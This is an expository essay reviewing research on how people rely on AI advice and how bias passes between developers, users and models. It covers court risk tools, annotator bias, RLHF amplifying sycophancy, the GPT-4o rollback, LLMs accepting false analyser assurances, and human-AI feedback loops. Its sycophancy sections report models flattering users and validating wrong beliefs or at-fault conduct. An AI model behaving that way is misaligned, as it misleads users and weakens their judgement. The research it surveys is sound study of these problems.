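Courts provide some of the best-known real examples. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) describes Albright's finding that racial disparities in Kentucky's initial bail decisions grew after the state introduced a risk assessment tool, because judges overrode its recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which introduced such a tool in 2002. They found no detectable public safety benefit and no reduction in imprisonment. Racial disparities increased in the courts where the tool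 seemed most influential, and judges were more lenient towards White defendants with high risk scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

These are records of real decisions with serious consequences, so they are more realistic than online experiments. But judges see things that researchers do not, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so some of the differences may have other explanations. Experiments avoid this problem by controlling what people see. In one of the earliest, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that laypeople who used a risk assessment raised their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for White ones.

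Selective adherence also occurs when the advice comes from a person. Another pair of experiments asked people to act on predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. However, they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would probably not have solved this problem.

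*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which participants' political preferences also compromised their oversight of an AI. The 5,798 participants had the final say over the AI's decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants, and they made 115,960 decisions in total.

Ge and colleagues asked whether developers could design a model that never makes decisions less fair, no matter which groups people follow it for. Suppose a loan officer approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from group A and 70% from group B, a disparity of 20 points. A model that approves 80% of both groups is fair on its own. But if the officer follows it only for group B, she approves 50% and 80%, and the disparity grows to 30 points. A model that approves 60% of both groups is safer. If she follows it for only one group, the disparity falls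 to 10 points, and if she follows it for both, it disappears.

The general rule is that the advice must lie between the rates at which the person already approves the two groups. More exactly, it must meet three conditions:

- The model's overall disparity is no larger than the person's.
- For every type of applicant, the model approves the disadvantaged group at least as often as the person does.
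- For every type of applicant, the model approves the advantaged group no more often than the person does.

If the person is already perfectly fair, the only safe model is one that copies her decisions exactly, because any other advice could create a disparity if she followed it for one group and ignored it for the other. Ge and colleagues prove that it can be impossible to build a model that is fair on its own, safe however the person relies on it, and more accurate than the person. They suggest that developers may sometimes do better to give up on making the model fair on its own, because the final decision is what matters.

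In simulations with Virginia sentencing data, a model designed this way performed well on accuracy and fairness across 170 judges who relied on advice very differently. The method requires a good estimate of how people decide without the tool, which a court may be able to get from old records but a new company will not. It is also very cautious because it guards against patterns of reliance that real judges may never show. Developers who knew how their users relied on advice could probably choose a more accurate model.

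### Harsh advice with an AI label

Reliance can also depend on who seems to have given the advice and on the direction of its error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in the version where the given mark was too harsh, and 2 in the version where it was too lenient.

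A teacher who left the mark unchanged would be 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points when the mark supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 when it supposedly came from an AI, about 14% more. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the estimated effect of the label was 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the average errors were about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

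Goulas and colleagues call this distance from the right mark the "grading fairness gap", although each teacher marked one exercise and the experiment did not compare groups of students. The result would matter for group disparities if an AI marked some groups more harshly than they deserved, because teachers would correct those marks less than they would correct the same marks from a colleague.

The AI label would matter less if the AI marked one group 3 points too low and another 3 points too high, putting groups that should be level 6 points apart. If the errors in teachers' final marks were all in the direction of the suggested mark, the averages imply that about 3.4 points of this gap would remain after their review with the AI label and 3.3 with the colleague label. The much larger problem is that teachers left over half of an obvious error in place, whether it was attributed to an AI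 or a colleague.

The researchers suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because they saw the AI as competent. That explanation doesn't fit well with the teachers' ratings of the AI's ability, which were lower than their ratings of a human colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying those marks.

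### Does a human check correct a biased model?

Many organisations have a person review an AI's recommendations, hoping the reviewer will catch the biased ones. Whether this works depends on which recommendations the reviewer rejects. Suppose a model wrongly turns down 20% of the qualified applicants from one group and none from another. If the reviewer ignores the model in a random fifth of cases and accepts every qualified applicant among them, the gap between the groups falls from 20 percentage points to 16. If she overrules only wrongful rejections and catches half of them, it falls to 10.

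The largest relevant experiment with professionals found no sign that they were this selective. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 people who worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded from the same research that human oversight alone is not enough and may perpetuate discrimination.

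This result suggests that human review is a weak safeguard against a biased model, but that repairing the model helps. If people follow a biased model and a fair one equally often, most of the improvement from switching to the fair one will reach the final decisions. With a reliance of 0.8, removing a 20-point disparity from the model removes 16 points from the outcome. The remaining disparity comes from the reviewers, and a better model cannot remove it unless they rely on the model more.

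Experiments on accuracy also give little reason to expect that reviewers will pick out the right errors. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes evidence pooled from many experiments that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on decisions and judgements. They tend to do better together when creating content. These results do not settle whether reviewers reduce bias, because a person could make a model's decisions fairer while making them less accurate overall. But a reviewer who cannot tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice will struggle to find the biased cases.

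A reviewer's own judgement is sometimes worse than the advice. Ge and colleagues describe research by Hoffman and colleagues on managers who used job tests in hiring. Managers who often went against the test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. They may have thought they were correcting the test when they were adding their own mistakes or biases.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, even though the AI was substantially more accurate. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, when both came partly from the same image. A shadow that misleads the radiologist may mislead the AI too, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than the radiologists assumed.

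A later experiment on online fact-checking also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, trace this largely to people's overconfidence in their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The simple formula leaves this out because it assumes that having a tool doesn't change how well people judge on their own. If a confident tool makes a reviewer read applications less carefully, her own judgment may get worse, and she is least likely to catch the AI's confident errors.

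In the Washington experiment, by contrast, the formula implies that people followed the AI about two-thirds of the time or more. The difference is probably partly because radiologists have expertise to fall back on, whereas the Washington participants were choosing between equally good résumés with nothing else to separate them. People can therefore rely too little on an accurate model in one job and reproduce a biased model's preferences in another. An employer cannot assume that its own staff will rely on AI to the same degree as the participants in one experiment.

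The radiology study suggests assigning most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. This avoids the errors people make in combining evidence, but it can create a new disparity. Suppose an AI approves 60% of loan applicants from any group and human staff approve 50%. If the bank sends 90% of group A's applications to the AI but only half of group B's, it will approve 59% of group A and 55% of group B. The AI and the staff each treat both groups the same, so the bank would have to audit how it assigns applications.

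Human review can make an algorithm's decisions seem fairer even if it corrects nothing. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human did. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation closed that gap overall, even when the review was minimal. It closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. An organisation could therefore gain public trust by adding a reviewer who approves almost everything, while doing almost nothing for the people its model disadvantages.

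## Human judgement in training, and design choices that shape reliance

In experiments on biased advice, researchers can separate the model's share of a disparity from the person's because they wrote the advice themselves. In practice, the two often mix before a recruiter sees anything. People label the data and rate the answers that a model learns from, so the model can learn their biases. A recruiter may also trust a score too much because of how a designer chose to display it. It is therefore unclear how sharply development bias can be distinguished from use bias.

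### Annotators who pass on their biases

Annotators are people who label data for developers, for example by marking social media posts as offensive or harmless. A filter trained on their labels also learns their mistakes.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes how annotators' judgements biased models that detect offensive posts on Twitter. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that the labels in widely used datasets linked African American English with offensiveness. Models trained on those datasets learned the link and were up to twice as likely to label posts in the dialect "offensive". When the researchers told annotators which dialect a post was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. The posts hadn't changed, so part of the problem was what the annotators knew when they read them.

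The choice of annotators also matters. The two online studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A toxicity filter trained on such ratings may therefore behave differently depending on which annotators the developer recruits.

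Developers often collect several labels for each post and keep the majority label, but this reduces only the errors that annotators don't share. Suppose three annotators independently judge a harmless post. If each has a 20% chance of calling it offensive, the majority will be wrong 10.4% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, because most annotators misread the post's dialect, the majority will be wrong 64.8% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single annotator.

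Suresh and Guttag classify annotators' cognitive biases as measurement bias, because they arise when someone measures the label. That makes them a development bias. They are harder to classify when annotators rely on AI, as they do when a model suggests labels and people only correct them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task, though specialists might have been influenced less. The annotators in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had a more objective task, checking an AI's labels on ten tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables didn't affect how people treated the other seven.

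Every error that an annotator leaves in place becomes training data for the next model. Automation bias, the standard example of a bias in use, then enters that model through its data. In the earlier notation, each label used to train the new model is a decision of the form h(f(x), z), where f is the model that suggested the label.

The annotation project in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) guarded against this by showing annotators a language model's labels only after they had made their own first judgement. The model's labels then helped catch examples that people had missed, a benefit that would have been lost if annotators had ignored all machine suggestions. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian.

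We can still separate use bias from development bias by treating these annotators as users of one system and developers of another. Accepting a wrong suggestion is then use bias with respect to the model that made it, and development bias with respect to the model that learns from it. This works, but it makes the classification less helpful for finding a remedy. A developer who knows only that the new model has a measurement bias might recruit more annotators, when the better fix is to hide the suggestions until the annotators have decided.

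### How raters teach a model to agree

Chatbots also learn from human judgement. After first training a model on text, developers show raters different replies to the same message, ask which is better, and tune the model towards the kind that raters prefer. If raters favour replies that agree with them, the model may learn to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

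Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this training.) Developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a number r, so that differences in r match the raters' choices:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

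If raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 60% of the time, the agreeing reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then makes high-reward replies more common. In the idealised version, it multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In this example, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 1.5^β.

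Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agreed with such beliefs 30% of the time before this training. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all corrections earn a lower one, the rate rises to 39% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 5. The raters preferred agreement only slightly, but strong training made it the model's usual response. If the raters had been indifferent, the reward would not have favoured agreement and the rate would have stayed at 30%.

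In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

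In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy, though it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Users' preference for agreement therefore probably affected the training and may also have helped the model pass its final test.

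Later measurements suggest that the bias in preference data exists but varies between questions. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so they favoured correction on most. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

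*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined people's choices between replies. It used a language model to grade how far each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In the HH-RLHF dataset, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of an open website, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user's claim was true.

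When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters in the Chatbot Arena dataset favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas annotators in the Community Alignment dataset disfavoured it by 2.3 points. A developer's choice of raters and instructions may therefore matter as much as any general human preference for agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. Their conclusion describes the data fairly, but they did not train models on the data, and training can amplify a small preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, close to the 60% in the example above. But many of those replies deserved to win, and a model could learn from them to agree only when it should.

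Even without human raters, a developer can build in some sycophancy by describing a good quality carelessly. In another experiment, the Meta team trained a small model with an AI judge that followed written criteria for a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Across 20 values, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. This effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Another 20 values, chosen at random, gave mixed results.

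### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied both the models and their users. They first tested 11 models on 11,587 requests and statements, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

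The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic replies.

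| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied (2a) | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, source label varied (2b) | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (3) | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic experiment, but still clear. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the sycophantic model 6–9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. Their quality ratings resemble the judgements that developers collect for preference training, so a reply that misleads a user could also earn a high reward.

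The kind of reply each person saw was assigned at random, so the replies must have caused the differences. But there was no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the gap may have come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from agreement making them surer. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement, so such a comparison would be hard to set up.

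Published criticism has focused on the comparison with humans. Shaoshuai Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's further objection that online comments may be a poor guide to real social life, where people flatter each other too. A friend might well have taken the Reddit poster's side. The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, says that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that judgements from online crowdworkers gave similar results. It leaves open whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do. This dispute affects the claim that models are more sycophantic than people, but not the three experiments, which compared one kind of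 reply with another.

In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which agreeable replies win people's trust and so keep them coming back. Cheng's participants had a single interaction and reported only what they intended to do, so their answers make the loop plausible but don't show that it happens.

A defender of a sharp line between development bias and use bias can say that sycophancy is two biases in a row. The first is the model's readiness to agree, which is a development bias because researchers can measure it with no user present. The second is the user's readiness to believe a flattering reply, which is a use bias. Raters and users may share the same weakness, but developers can still change the model without changing the users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the rate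 of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so developers can build a model that rarely does this, at least on that test.

This defence is harder to make because OpenAI took part of its reward from people already using ChatGPT, which conflicts with defining development as everything that happens before use. The defender can reply that those people were using an earlier version and that each version should be dated separately. The defence is also harder because the same model can become more sycophantic after training. Many assistants store a short profile of the user and add it to each request. In the Meta tests, a matching profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

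The defender can say that the profile is part of the input x, and that the model f already tended to adjust its answers to fit it. That preserves the distinction, but the easiest fix may be for the company that runs the assistant to leave the profile out when a user needs a factual correction.

### Display, labels and tone

Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of over-reliance into three groups: features of the model, such as fluent and confident language; features of the system around it, such as explanations and added steps; and features of the user, such as limited time. Designers choose the model and system features, including default settings, but these choices lead to errors only when a user acts on them.

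In the earlier hiring example, the model underrated applicant B. The applicant still got an interview when the recruiter gave the score a weight of 0.5, but not when she gave it 0.9. A designer could raise the recruiter's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 by adding a badge that reads "high confidence", without changing the model or the score.

Experiments that change one such feature at a time have given mixed results. In experiment 2a, Cheng and colleagues wrote the replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, but it did change how much sycophancy raised their trust in the AI's integrity.

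In experiment 2b, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated the replies higher for quality and trust, and were more willing to return to their source. Yet the label made no detectable difference to how far the replies changed participants' judgement, which suggests that a notice saying "written by AI" would do little to protect people from AI influence. Labels may matter more in other tasks, as teachers in Greece corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it.

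People may find sycophancy hard to notice partly because of how models phrase it. According to Stanford University's (2026) account of Cheng's research, the AIs rarely wrote that a user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. Participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as equally objective. In experiment 2b, those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by sycophancy. But the researchers measured that perception rather than assigning it, so people who are easily persuaded may be more likely to see advisers as objective.

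Other design features have clearer effects. The order of flights in the airline reservation systems and the explanations beside an AI's advice both changed what people did, without changing the quality of the flights or the advice.

The rational benchmark of Guo and colleagues offers a way to divide blame between a screen's design and its reader. It considers how well someone would do if they made perfect use of everything on the screen. If even this ideal reader would go wrong because the screen hides how uncertain a score is, the fault lies in the design. If the ideal reader would do well but real recruiters do badly, the fault lies in how they use the screen.

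This test gives definite answers, but some are odd. Suppose a hiring tool ticks "reject" in advance for every score below 60 and lets the recruiter untick it. The ideal reader would ignore the tick, because it adds no information to the score. By this test, then, recruiters are at fault for every good applicant they lose by leaving the tick in place. Yet the designer could have predicted the problem and could remove the tick in an afternoon. Training every recruiter to ignore it would take much longer and might not work.

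### When the one relying is an AI

Language models increasingly receive advice themselves. For example, a model that looks for security flaws in software may first receive a report from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when such a report is wrong. They used pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it, and asked models to judge each function safe or vulnerable.

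Some of the analyser's notes were true. Others were false assurances, such as that the code checks a number before using it when it does not, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. A model could refute any false note by reading the code. The table shows results for one model, deepseek-chat, with true and false notes about the same operations.

| False note | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes | Answers disputing the false note |
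|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance about flawed code | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| Alarm about fixed code | 67% | 79% | 80% |

False alarms made the model more accurate. It typically examined the relevant line, found the check and rejected the alarm. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models and found the same pattern on average. False assurances reduced four of the seven models' accuracy on flawed code by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any model in the study. All the models came from four Chinese companies, so the results may not apply to others.

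This looks a lot like automation bias in people, who also stop searching once a machine reports no problems. The evidence that the error was avoidable is stronger than in most human studies. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore usually spot a false assurance, but it often didn't check during the audit. False assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute, because the model has to establish that something is missing.

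Telling models to be careful was an unreliable fix. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 18 points on one set of functions, but by only 7 on a fresh set, which could have been chance. Checking the assurances in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On 300 new pairs, accuracy on flawed code with false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could also have been chance.

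A warning worked better in another setting. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had GPT-4.1 sort items into categories. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier judge along with other details. With a warning in the prompt, the wrong label had no measurable effect on accuracy, but the sample of 219 items was too small to rule out a drop of up to five points.

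Over-reliance by a model is a development bias under the definitions used so far, because use bias enters through people and no person has yet read the model's verdict. If a(x) is the analyser's report on some code x, the model's output is f(x) = g(a(x), x), where g is how the model combines the report with its own reading of the code. The over-reliance is in g, which is part of f. An engineer who reads the verdict can also over-rely on it, and that would be a use bias in h.

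This answer should satisfy anyone who defends the sharp line, since it separates every machine error from every human one. But it also means that over-reliance is no longer only a use bias. The same failure to check counts as use bias in a human auditor and as development bias in a model that takes over the job, even if both read the same report and approve the same flawed code.

It is also unclear which developer is responsible. Liu and Gao suggest that training models to agree with users might make them accept reassuring statements, or that prompts about security might make alarms stand out, but their study does not distinguish between these explanations. The company that built the model could address a problem caused by training, while the company that connected the model to the analyser is better placed to address one caused by the prompt. The second company may see itself as a user of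 the model, but it is also a developer of the auditing system its engineers rely on.

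## Feedback between people's judgements and AI systems

Like annotators who leave a model's wrong labels in place, people who use a system in their ordinary work can pass its errors on to the next model, even though they don't mean to label anything. Suppose a recruiter rejects several good applicants because a tool underrated them. The company's files now list them as rejected. If the developers use those files to train the tool's next version, the bias in use becomes a bias in the data, and it will affect the advice the recruiter gets from the new version. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the people or records that it or a later system learns from.

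Some feedback loops arise because people pick up a system's bias and carry it into later decisions. Others arise because the system's output determines what people observe and record.

### A small bias in judging faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The rate was 57% in the first quarter of the task and 52% after that.

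The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of 300 new arrays as "more sad", although only half of them were.

The network probably exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. People disagree about unclear arrays, and a network that has to pick one answer does best by picking the more common one. Suppose that 70% of arrays are clear and split evenly between sad and happy, and that 60% of people call each unclear array "more sad". People then answer "more sad" 35% + 18% = 53% of the time. A network that always gives the more common answer does so 35% + 30% = 65% of the time.

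Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on different labels. Bias here means the percentage of "more sad" answers above 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias in labels | Bias of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Correct, except for a few switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3% | 15% |
| Random, with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3% | 50% |

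When the labels were random, the network could not use the faces to predict them. It matched 53% of the labels by answering "more sad" every time. Answering "more sad" in a random 53% of cases would have matched only about 50%.

Developers could avoid some of this exaggeration by having the network report a probability. In the invented example, a network that gave each unclear array a 60% chance of being "more sad" would be no more biased than the people it learned from, though users might still treat 60% as a yes.

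### What the network taught new people

To test whether the bias would pass from the AI back to people, Glickman and Sharot recruited another 50 participants. Working alone, these people answered "more sad" for 49.9% of arrays. They then judged 300 more arrays. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs 33% of the time.

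The researchers focused mainly on the answers participants gave before seeing the AI's answer for the same array. On average, 56.3% of these answers were "more sad", with the share rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Participants could not have been copying the AI, so they must have learned a general tendency to see sadness.

People who learned from other people did not change in this way. In a parallel experiment, 50 participants took the network's place. They studied the original group's answers and then judged new arrays. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not clearly different from the original group's 53%. Another 50 people then saw those answers while doing the task. They answered "more sad" 50.6% of the time before the experiment and 51.5% during it, a difference that could be due to chance.

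Two more groups helped to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI. One saw the network's answers labelled as human, and the other saw human answers labelled as AI.

| Real source | Label | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
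| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points (no clear change) |

The AI label had more effect than the network's answers on whether people gave way in a disagreement, but less effect on what they learned. Averaged over the table, seeing the network's answers added about 3.5 points to the rise, and the AI label added about 2.

The experiment shows that training can turn a bias too small to spread between people into one large enough to spread. It doesn't show that people learn a bias more readily from a machine than from an equally biased person, because the network's bias was 15 points and the human advisers' was about 5, so participants who saw the network's answers had more bias to learn.

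Glickman and Sharot also did not test a complete feedback loop. They measured how people's answers affected the network and how the network then affected new people. They did not train a second network on the new people's answers, so the idea that the bias would keep growing is an inference. They did not test how long the effect lasts either. The bias was 3 points among the first participants and 6 points among the last, or 11 points in the final block.

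The original participants had also become less biased with practice. Without the first quarter of each person's answers, the network would have been trained on answers with a bias of about 2 points instead of 3. The network therefore reproduced a beginner's mistake, and people picked it up from the network after they had already stopped making it.

### Accurate advice, and images of professions

People can also learn to be more accurate from an AI. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked in turn with a program that was always correct, one that gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one that made random errors just as large on average. Again, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the program's.

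With the biased program, people's estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The program with random errors produced no clear bias. In longer experiments with 50 people each, the biased program raised estimates by about 5 points and the accurate one cut the average error by 3.6 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally strong. A company that relied on asking its staff whether a tool had changed their judgement would probably miss some of the tool's influence.

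Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers. Participants repeatedly saw six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing Stable Diffusion's images and 38.2% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

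This experiment tests only how images affect people's judgements. Participants also answered the same question just before and just after seeing pictures of "financial managers", so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found similar effects in experiments whose plan they had published in advance. Participants looked at six generated faces and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of US accountants who are men. Compared with people who saw no images, participants gave higher estimates on three of four questions after seeing stereotyped faces, and lower estimates on all four after seeing more varied faces. The researchers counted lower estimates as less biased, though a lower estimate isn't always more accurate.

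Telling participants that an artist rather than an AI had made the images made no detectable difference, but the label did matter in the face-judging task. One possible reason is that users weigh an AI's judgement of a face against their own, so it helps to know who is better at the task, whereas a picture can leave an impression regardless of who made it.

Deeper associations seem harder to change. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reported three studies with 1,881 people. The studies used a test of how quickly people sort words for men and words for brilliance with the same key, where a higher score means a stronger association. People who saw only strongly stereotyped images of occupations scored 0.18, and people who saw only images of objects and animals scored 0.20, so the stereotyped images did not strengthen the association.

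Images that reversed the stereotypes, such as female physicists and male nurses, lowered the score to 0.10 in the first study. In the second, people who saw these images scored 0.11, which was lower than the 0.18 of people who saw no images but not clearly lower than the 0.15 of people who saw neutral ones. The third study found no reduction. Sim and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of stereotyped images may be too little to strengthen an association that is already strong. Six pictures add little to a lifetime of exposure to stereotypes, even if they may look like evidence about the share of men among accountants. Nobody in these studies saw biased images every day for a year, which would be closer to how people see them online.

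### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

Many experiments, including Allan and colleagues' tests of stereotyped advice, measure people's decisions while they can still see the advice. The participants could therefore be following the advice without learning from it, and only learning would carry a bias into work they do without the system.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people had learned from a simulated AI by taking it away. Participants looked at squares of dark and light cells, representing tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. They only had to see which colour was more common. The AI was right about 50 of 60 samples but wrong about all ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

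In an experiment with 199 people, those who used an AI misjudged 35% of ten samples that the AI had misclassified, while those working alone misjudged 6%. After the AI was switched off, people who had used it still misjudged 18% of samples of this kind, compared with 5% for the others. Former users were also more likely than the others to repeat the direction of the AI's error on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the AI had never given advice.

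Another 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical samples while using it and 33% afterwards without it. Those who started alone misjudged 7%, then 37% once they had the AI. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

Collecting fresh data may therefore fail to break a feedback loop. If a company switches off a biased tool and asks its former users to label new cases unaided, their labels may still contain the tool's errors.

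The same researchers later tested whether warnings help (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). Some participants read that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. In an experiment with 198 people, those who read the warning made fewer errors on the critical samples, both while using the AI and afterwards. In the next experiment, with 243 people, the warning made little difference while participants were using the AI. They misjudged 32% of the critical samples with the warning and 35% without it.

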